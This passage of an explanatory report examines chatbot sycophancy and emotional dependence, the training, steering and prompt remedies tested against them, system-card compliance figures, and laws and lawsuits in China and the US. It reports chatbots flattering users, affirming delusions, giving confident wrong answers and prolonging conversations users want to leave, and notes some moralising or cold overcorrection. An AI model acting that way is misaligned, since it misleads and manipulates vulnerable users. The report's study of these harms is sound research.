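This analysis shows which messages tended to follow which, but it doesn't establish cause. Something that affected both sides, such as a shift in topic or a sleepless week, could produce some of the same pattern. The labels also record what people wrote, and someone may hold a belief for days before typing it. Mehta and colleagues considered a proper experiment unethical because it would mean trying to provoke delusions in people.

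They also noticed that some of the conversations seemed to begin as role-play or fiction and gradually became sincere, so the delusion may not have existed when the chat began. More often, the user probably brought the first idea, as Nora did when she opened the chat already believing that she was right. The chatbot could still have influenced her belief afterwards.

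## Which changes to models and products reduce the harms

A developer who wanted to protect Nora could change the model behind her chatbot, change the product built around it, or try to change how she uses it. Researchers have mostly tested changes to the model, because they can send it thousands of messages in an afternoon. They have much less evidence on whether any of these changes leaves users better off.

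### Training a model to stand firm

If preference training makes a model sycophantic, an obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees too readily. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers working on remedies often do this. In the earlier example, training raised the probability of the flattering reply from 50% to 88%. A penalty of 0.5 would cancel that reply's reward advantage and keep its probability at 50%, and a penalty of 1 would lower it to 12%.

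The hard part is deciding which replies to penalise. Suppose a user is right about something, and raters sensibly give agreement a reward 1 point higher than a needless objection. Without a penalty, a model that started out agreeing 50% of the time would learn to agree 98% of the time. If a 1-point penalty meant for flattery is also applied to this correct agreement, it cancels the higher reward, and the model will object half the time.

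Real training can overcorrect in a similar way. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small open models to keep a correct answer when a user objected without giving a reason. On four sets of questions, they then measured how often each model dropped a right answer under pressure without evidence, and how often it corrected a wrong answer after reading a note with good evidence.

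Training made models give way less often in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In 9 of those 12, the model also became less likely to correct itself on at least one measure. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B gave way 33 percentage points less often on a fact-checking test but accepted good evidence about 50 points less often. Qwen3-8B, which seldom gave way before training, did so more often afterward on all four question sets. When the researchers trained models both to resist giving way and to correct themselves, both skills improved in 9 of the 16 combinations, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

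Suppressing sycophancy may interfere less with self-correction in models that reason at length. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that it suppressed self-correction when a model had to answer briefly, but not when the model had room to finish reasoning.

Another approach is to reward models separately for resisting pressure and for using evidence. Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, argue that a single reward score can't distinguish a model that gives way to pressure from one that ignores evidence. They split the reward into five parts, for resisting pressure, using the evidence provided, staying consistent, avoiding agreement for its own sake, and being factually correct. This reduced sycophancy by up to 17 points on a test where users hint at the answer they expect, a form of pressure that wasn't in the training.

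It is hard to prevent sycophancy by filtering the training data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined training a "student" model on pairs of replies from different "teacher" models. The student's sycophancy closely tracked how sycophantic one teacher was relative to the other, although no single example looked sycophantic. Filtering the examples did not prevent this unless it removed a large part of the data.

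Researchers also disagree about which stage of training to fix. Some have found that models already agree with users after pre-training, while others have found that models barely do this until later. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues conclude in *FIGS* (2026) that nobody has yet established a fix at the training stage.

### Rewarding what users approve of later

OpenAI partly blamed short-term feedback for the sycophancy of its GPT-4o update, which suggests asking users to rate replies later. Nora might give tonight's reply a thumbs-up but regret it after her sister hasn't spoken to her for a month. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues treat this conflict between immediate and long-term well-being as a basic problem for designers in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*.

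Delayed ratings would probably catch harms that users come to regret, but miss false beliefs that they still hold. If Nora still believes a month later that the sale was illegal, she will still approve of the reply that told her so. Delayed ratings also reflect other events since the reply, so they are a noisier measure of its quality.

### Adjusting a model's activations

Developers can also change a model's internals after it has been trained. A model's attention heads pass information from one place in the text to another. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that carry a user's opinion into the answer. Switching off a small number of them substantially reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact.

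But a different set of heads was involved when the user only asked something like "Are you sure?" This fits Huang and Zhang's finding that a model's resistance to one kind of pressure barely predicts its resistance to the other. A developer would need to find and test a remedy for each kind.

A model can stay factually accurate and still become less open to correction. Ma and colleagues found that the components behind giving way overlap substantially with those behind accepting justified correction, and that steering a model away from giving way often also weakened its response to justified correction. Separating the two directions before steering gave modest gains that varied by model. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, the doses of the steering vector that made a model less sycophantic also made it colder.

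### Written rules

OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, the Model Spec, tell models not to flatter users or agree with them all the time. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company made several goals more explicit in October 2025, including that models should support users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to mental distress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that a model should not encourage users of any age to form exclusive or dependent relationships with it. With teenagers, it should also refuse romantic role-play and never present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

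Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution under which Claude should not flatter people or foster reliance they would not endorse on reflection. By that standard, it is fine for Nora to use a chatbot to read bank statements, but probably not to overrule her aunt.

A rule matters only if training makes the model follow it, and even a well-meant rule can backfire. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, instructing small models to be supportive made them more sycophantic.

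### OpenAI's figures on emotional reliance

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer put this at about 1.2 million people a week, given more than 800 million users. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change these figures substantially because such conversations are so rare.

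OpenAI had recently retrained ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 clinicians. It wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, then used them to train the model and track its behaviour. When a user says they prefer AI to real people, the new model responds that it is there to add to what people offer, not to replace them.

OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its rules on emotional reliance became about 80% less common in recent real use after the change. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, compliance with those rules rose from 50% to 97%. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on 507 replies judged that the new model gave 42% fewer undesirable replies.

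The clinicians' figure is the most informative of the three because clinicians could use their own judgement, while the automated test partly shows that the model learned its graders' rules. But the clinicians' figure uses an older model for comparison, and any two clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time across the sensitive topics. None of the three measures shows whether users became less dependent.

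The retraining coincided with little loss elsewhere. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that accuracy on short factual questions fell from 46% to 44%. The addendum also shows why a company's general assurances are hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had said that the original GPT-5 was meaningfully better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance, but that model's August version failed nearly half of the new test.

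### What newer system cards report

OpenAI has since moved to a harder test, in which a simulated user adapts to the model's replies over a long conversation and tries to draw out bad ones. The table shows the percentage of replies that complied with policy, as reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| Model | Emotional reliance | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 75.3% |
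| GPT-5.2 | 95.3% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 99.1% |

Scores rose, fell and partly recovered, so a developer can't assume that a problem solved in one model will stay solved in the next. Even at 95.3%, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 62% chance of containing at least one bad reply if each reply failed independently. Failures probably cluster, and ordinary users push less hard than the simulated ones, so the real chance is likely lower. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance in a separate test of OpenAI's rules for teenagers.

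Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 and gives slightly more discouraging, dismissive or moralising replies, which it calls "wet blanket" replies. In Huang and Zhang's tests, however, Sonnet 5 gave in less than Sonnet 4.6 to mild questioning but more to a stated opinion.

Anthropic's results on user well-being show no clear trend as its models become more capable, though its summaries combine well-being with other safety topics. Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 and described the results for Claude Mythos 5.1 as mixed compared with Mythos 5.

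### Whether warmth can survive without sycophancy

"Wet blanket" replies raise the question of whether a chatbot has to be cold to be frank. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment suggested that warmth itself makes models less reliable. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that much of the decline comes from retraining a model on casual conversations and then testing it on something else.

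One experiment compared copies of three models trained on nearly 16,000 shared ChatGPT conversations, with either the original replies or warm rewrites. Training on the original replies reduced performance about as much overall as training on the warm ones. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's score on a test of common falsehoods fell from 74% to 65% with either version. Warmth still seemed to do some harm, since in two of the three models the warm copies did worse on trivia than those trained on the original replies.

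This weakens the case against warmth but doesn't overturn it, because it doesn't explain why Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models made fewer errors than their warm ones. Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test could hardly have detected extra harm, because the three models already gave the non-sycophantic answer only 4% to 6% of the time.

Shi and colleagues also tried matching the tone to the task, with direct replies for mathematics, firm ones for users seeking agreement and warm ones for emotional support. The share of Llama's answers that were non-sycophantic rose from 3.7% to 9.6%, the largest gain from any of their training methods, but the model still sided with the user more than 90% of the time.

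Current models give more reason for optimism. Pulipaka and colleagues built 500 scenarios in which a simulated user sends five messages, adapting the pressure to the chatbot's replies. An AI judge scored sycophancy separately from coldness, defined as ignoring, distorting or overriding what the user had shared. The researchers tested eight models with an ordinary prompt and with one that put accuracy first. They also wrote a balanced prompt for four of the models, asking for both firmness and proportionate warmth. The table shows the percentage of scenarios that each of two models failed.

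| Prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | at most 0.9% |

The accuracy prompt made all eight models less sycophantic, but it also made them all colder, five of them significantly. The balanced prompt cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in the four models tested, without increasing coldness. Under the ordinary and accuracy prompts, no model failed to revise its position when the user gave good evidence, so the stubbornness that Ma and colleagues found in small retrained models did not appear here.

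The researchers tuned the balanced prompt against the rules the judge applied, so the prompt would probably do less well elsewhere. Still, the results show that a chatbot can be considerably franker than its default and remain kind. They also suggest that conversations like Nora's need the most work. Failures were most frequent in scenarios about family and friends, and 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply, so a single-message test would have missed them.

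### Reminders, breaks and other product changes

Zhang and colleagues recommend that companion chatbots make clear that they are not people, have no feelings and cannot replace human care. The AI-label experiments described earlier suggest that this would have a limited effect on how close users feel to a chatbot and how much its approval influences them. A reminder in the middle of a long, intimate chat could work better or worse than a label at the start.

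OpenAI has added prompts to take a break during long sessions, but its announcement includes no figures on whether people take one or feel better for it. Whether the user then returns to the same conversation may matter more than the break itself. Moore and colleagues found that long conversations made chatbots behave worse, and returning to one brings back all of its earlier text. Starting a new conversation would remove the influence of that text, unless the product's memory restored it.

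Kirk and colleagues' trial is the closest test of limiting the feelings a model claims to have. Its relationship-avoiding models left people less attached but did not improve their well-being. The researchers also changed self-disclosure, personal interest and sycophancy, so banning only statements like "I missed you" might achieve much less.

A product could instead check for signs of harm as a conversation develops. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested a version of Claude as a monitor on 30 invented dialogues. Ten showed a one-sided attachment forming, ten showed only sycophancy, and ten showed neither. The monitor judged each dialogue five times after every message.

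When all five judgements had to agree before blocking, the monitor caught all ten attachment dialogues and raised no false alarms. When only three had to agree, it also blocked six of the ten sycophantic dialogues. Claude both wrote and judged the dialogues, so real conversations would be harder. The method also processed about ten times as much text as an ordinary chatbot. One dialogue triggered the monitor with its first message, in which the user called the chatbot the only source they still trusted.

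### Slowing down acceptance

Hedging can reduce overtrust, since hesitant answers shift people's beliefs less than confident ones. But it helps only if the chatbot hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. If Nora's chatbot hedged equally on every question, its hedging would give her no more reason to doubt its false claim about the law than its correct reading of a bank statement.

Making people do some of the thinking looks more promising. In the experiment with Turkish students, having the chatbot give hints instead of answers largely removed the harm to later exam results. A chatbot could ask Nora how her sister would describe the sale before offering an opinion. But Nora wants comfort and, unlike students preparing for an exam, may just close the chat.

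### Warning and training users

A warning has to give people information they can use. The warned users in Chandra and colleagues' simulations knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, whereas "This chatbot may make mistakes" gives people very little information. A more useful warning would tell Nora that the chatbot often sides with whoever is typing, and suggest that she describe the quarrel from her sister's side in a new chat and compare the answers.

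Practice may teach people more than a notice does, since rewards and immediate feedback helped participants in Shaw and Nave's experiment reject wrong advice. But the experiment did not test whether people stayed more careful afterwards, and nobody can immediately tell Nora the correct answer in a family quarrel.

### The commercial obstacle

A company that makes its chatbot franker risks losing users to competitors that don't. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people try three unlabelled chatbots, more than half said the sycophantic one was the one they most wanted to keep talking to. A company can also see a fall in ratings immediately, but it has to study its users to detect dependence. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before its joint research with MIT.

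Companies may lose less than they fear by making chatbots frank. In the experiments described earlier, making an ordinary chatbot even more flattering gained it nothing. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people came to like the cold models more over the month. If much of what users dislike about frank chatbots is their coldness, something like the balanced prompt could avoid part of the loss.

Reducing emotional reliance should be commercially easier than reducing sycophancy. OpenAI estimates that such reliance affects a fraction of one per cent of weekly users, while sycophancy helps make the product pleasant for everyone.

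### Harms these remedies leave in place

None of these tests tracked whom people consulted, so they provide no evidence that any remedy restores a displaced authority. OpenAI's retrained model recommends contacting friends and family, but the company measured the recommendation, not whether users followed it. Better training also can't supply facts that the user leaves out. A perfectly frank model would still have only Nora's account of the sale, and could at most point out this limit and prompt her for the rest.

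These tests also largely miss relationships that develop over months. The simulated conversations in FIGS end after five replies, and a chatbot that behaves well in each one could still become someone's only confidant. Maeda and Stark say that current remedies for companion apps don't account for the many people who help create a chatbot's character. A new rule for the underlying model may do little to change a character that users have written to be jealous or devoted.

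A change meant to reduce these harms can be a loss for people who are already attached to a model, as it was for many users of GPT-4o. A developer planning to make a companion more candid could at least announce the change early and let people keep their old conversations.

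## What laws and courts require

A company that makes its chatbot more frank may lose users to competitors, but a law can bind all the companies at once. Since 2025, China and at least eleven US states have passed laws on chatbots that talk like people. Most of these rules protect children, deal with suicidal users or require a notice that the chatbot is not human. Few of them would help Nora, an adult who knows she is talking to a program.

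### China's measures

The broadest rules are China's interim measures on anthropomorphic AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued on 10 April 2026. They took effect on 15 July. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the measures cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and style of communication to provide the public in China with sustained emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants and educational tools are exempt unless they involve such interaction.

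Article 8 forbids providers from excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and thereby damaging users' real relationships. It also bans psychological manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their interests. Under Article 10, providers may not make it a goal to replace social contact or induce dependence.

Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) reads Article 8 as banning excessive catering to users that either induces dependence or damages relationships, but the Japanese translation appears to require both. If both are required, a company could lawfully flatter a user into dependence as long as the flattery did not damage the user's relationships.

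The measures also set more specific duties:

- Providers must make clear to users that they are talking to AI and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display a prominent warning.
- When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to prevent it. This would rule out many of the clinging replies that researchers found in five of six companion apps.
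- If a user has extreme mood swings, the service must produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If the user is at clear risk of suicide or faces a serious financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
- Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for other anthropomorphic services, and providers must offer a mode for minors with time limits and alerts for guardians.

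Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can impose fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health is harmed. Such a fine is trivial for a large company, but regulators can also suspend the service. Just Security notes that the required safety assessments have no separate category for emotional dependence, although this is the main focus of the measures.

### California

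California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. They must also have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services. If they know that a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexual content. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

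*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that SB 243 defines companion chatbots by what they can do, so the law probably covers some general-purpose products. But even if it covers Nora's chatbot, it does not prohibit flattery.

In September 2026, California replaced SB 243's rules for minors with much stricter ones in SB 1119, or Adam's Law. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Operators that allow children must assess the risks before release, undergo independent audits and turn off persistent memory by default.

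Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But according to Eichen and Leong, if the threat is credible and imminent, the operator can comply by either alerting a linked parent or offering the child direct access to a crisis line. OpenAI supported the law.

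### New York

New York's first AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. It defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and carrying on a dialogue about personal matters (New York State Senate, *Definitions*, 2025). The law exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so it may not cover a general-purpose chatbot.

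The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) obliges operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) sets out the other main duty, to notify users that they are not talking to a human. The notice must appear at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, though the opening notice is required only once a day. These duties protect adults as well as children, but they don't restrict flattery or attempts to create attachment.

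A second law, signed on 28 October 2026, goes much further for minors. From 1 January 2027, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) prohibits twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature, including:

- flattery or sycophancy;
- suggestions that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions;
- claims to have a personal or professional relationship with the user, or to be an authority figure;
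- personal opinions and emotional appeals;
- use of personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago; and
- encouragement to keep secrets, withdraw from other people or avoid professional help.

The law covers almost any generative AI system that holds a conversation, with exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service. An operator may provide these features only after using an accepted method to establish that the user is not a minor. If Nora lived in New York, the law would bar her chatbot from flattering her only until the company had established that she was an adult.

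The law does not define sycophancy. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes the policy analyst Justine Gluck asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The 106 researchers surveyed about sycophancy disagreed widely on which behaviours count. A court could probably recognise sycophancy in a chatbot that calls every school essay brilliant, but it would have more trouble with one that leaves out an awkward fact. The ban on personal opinions could also discourage frank statements such as "I think you were unfair to your sister".

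### Which harms the laws cover

Eleven states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026 (Eichen and Leong, *Chatbot laws*, 2026). Oregon's and Washington's both take effect on 1 January 2027. Oregon requires operators to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors (MultiState, *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*). Washington restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors, which include building romantic bonds and presenting purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship (IAPP, *A view from DC*). Tennessee has banned AI systems from posing as licensed mental health professionals (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

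The table shows which of the four harms each law addresses most directly.

| Law | In force | Harms addressed |
|---|---|---|
| China's measures | 15 July 2026 | Emotional dependence at any age, and excessive catering linked to it; replacing social contact as a goal |
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Emotional dependence, only through break reminders for minors |
| California Adam's Law | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Emotional dependence among minors, partly by limiting memory |
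| New York's 2025 law | 5 November 2025 | None directly; it requires notices and crisis referrals |
| New York's 2026 law | 1 January 2027 | Sycophancy, emotional dependence and displaced authority, for minors |
| Oregon and Washington | 1 January 2027 | Emotional dependence among minors |
| Tennessee | 1 July 2026 | Overtrust caused by false professional credentials |

Overtrust gets the least attention. Tennessee's law and New York's ban on authority-figure roles address reasons someone might trust a chatbot too much. But the chatbot Nora asked about the sale of the car confidently gave her a wrong answer without claiming to be a lawyer, and none of these laws is aimed at confident errors of this kind.

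Most new US rules on chatbots have come from the states, though federal proposals also include restrictions. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to make clear that people are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. It also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. Neither provision mentions flattery or emotional dependence, so applying the ban to an ordinary sycophantic chatbot would require proof of both manipulation and significant harm.

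### Lawsuits over deaths and delusions

In one of the best-known private lawsuits, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer and Google in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She argued, among other things, that the chatbot was a defective product. The developer replied that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 2025, a federal judge declined to accept that defence at such an early stage and let most of the claims proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

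Adam Raine's parents also relied on product liability when they sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. Allan Brooks, who had become convinced that he had made a mathematical discovery, sued OpenAI that November.

On 14 October 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection law. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and OpenAI also faced dozens of private suits.

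OpenAI responded that it had built protections for young people, including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It also called for industry-wide rules. The eight suits are at an early stage.

Under consumer protection law, a state can usually win by showing that a company's practices were deceptive or unfair, without proving that its product caused a particular death. This is a considerable advantage, because it is hard to prove whether a chatbot caused a delusion or made an existing illness worse. The states also treat sycophancy as a cause of overtrust. Some experimental evidence supports this, since people trust a chatbot more when it approves of their conduct than when it condemns it.

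Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harms, even though they can't control every reply. They compare chatbots with novels such as Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, which people blamed for a rise in suicides after its publication in 1774. Unlike a novelist, a company can monitor how people respond in conversations and update its chatbot accordingly. Their argument is moral, but a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care could consider the same facts.

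### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test the safety of companion chatbots, limit harm to children and teenagers, and inform users and parents of the risks. The commission used a power that allows it to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Nearly a year later, Just Security reported that the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

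### When protection takes something away

China's measures immediately hurt some users. On the day they took effect, Doubao and Qwen, the country's two largest consumer AI apps, shut down the personas that users had created, after about ten days' notice. Tencent's Yuanbao had done the same on 30 June. Just Security describes users mourning personas modelled on dead relatives and others angry at losing a companion they had come to see as a lover, while some parents were relieved.

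The measures did not explicitly require closing the personas for adults. They ban virtual partners only for minors and even encourage companionship services for older people. But the phrase "sustained emotional interaction" is vague, and closing the personas was a quick way to reduce the legal risk. The measures require advance notice when a service closes and let users copy their chat histories, but users can't keep talking to the companion.

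ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, and smaller apps kept running. This illustrates Xu and colleagues' objection that people who lose emotional support on a regulated platform may move to unsupervised open models and role-play communities. A rule could then make the largest apps safer while increasing the total risk.

Xu and colleagues also object to rules based on lists of vulnerable groups. Someone who was coping well in January may be vulnerable in March after a divorce, and an age check won't reveal that. They would rather have systems respond to signs in the conversation, such as growing isolation or repeated requests to confirm a suspicion. But they accept that age still matters for children, because a chatbot may shape a child's expectations of relationships without any visible sign in the chat. A drawback of their approach is that companies would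 have to monitor intimate conversations more closely.

Bye and Kuhlmann object more fundamentally to rules that assume relationships with AI are unhealthy and that users need protection from delusion, citing China's measures, SB 243 and New York's 2025 law as examples. They accept that the harms are real and that companies have a duty of care. But in their view, these rules override people's interpretations of their own experience, whereas an ordinary product warning describes what the product may do and leaves the interpretation to them. Bye and Kuhlmann want regulators to admit that they are doing this, give their reasons, take account of the drawbacks and let users challenge the decision.

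This criticism applies to some of the laws more than others. For adults, SB 243 requires a notice only where a reasonable person would be misled, so people who know what the chatbot is can value it as they like. New York's repeated notices also go to people who were never confused. China's measures come closest to what Bye and Kuhlmann describe, because they require a company to judge when a user's attachment has become excessive. Users can, however, file complaints.

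Regulators justify their rules partly by pointing to how companies design these products. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) cites the "emotional manipulation risks" of companion chatbots, especially in their responses to suicidal users. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law and other child-safety bills, he argued that parents can't compete with companies' engineering and algorithms. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) reports that Chinese regulators point to users' growing emotional dependence. Just Security cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over a fifth tended to depend on AI instead of thinking for themselves.

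Users' own accounts can't fully answer these concerns, because users can't see whether a company has tuned the replies to keep them talking. Regulators can restrict that kind of design without deciding what anyone's relationship with a chatbot means. For example, China's rule against obstructing users who want to leave lets people keep the companions they value, unlike the removal of personas.
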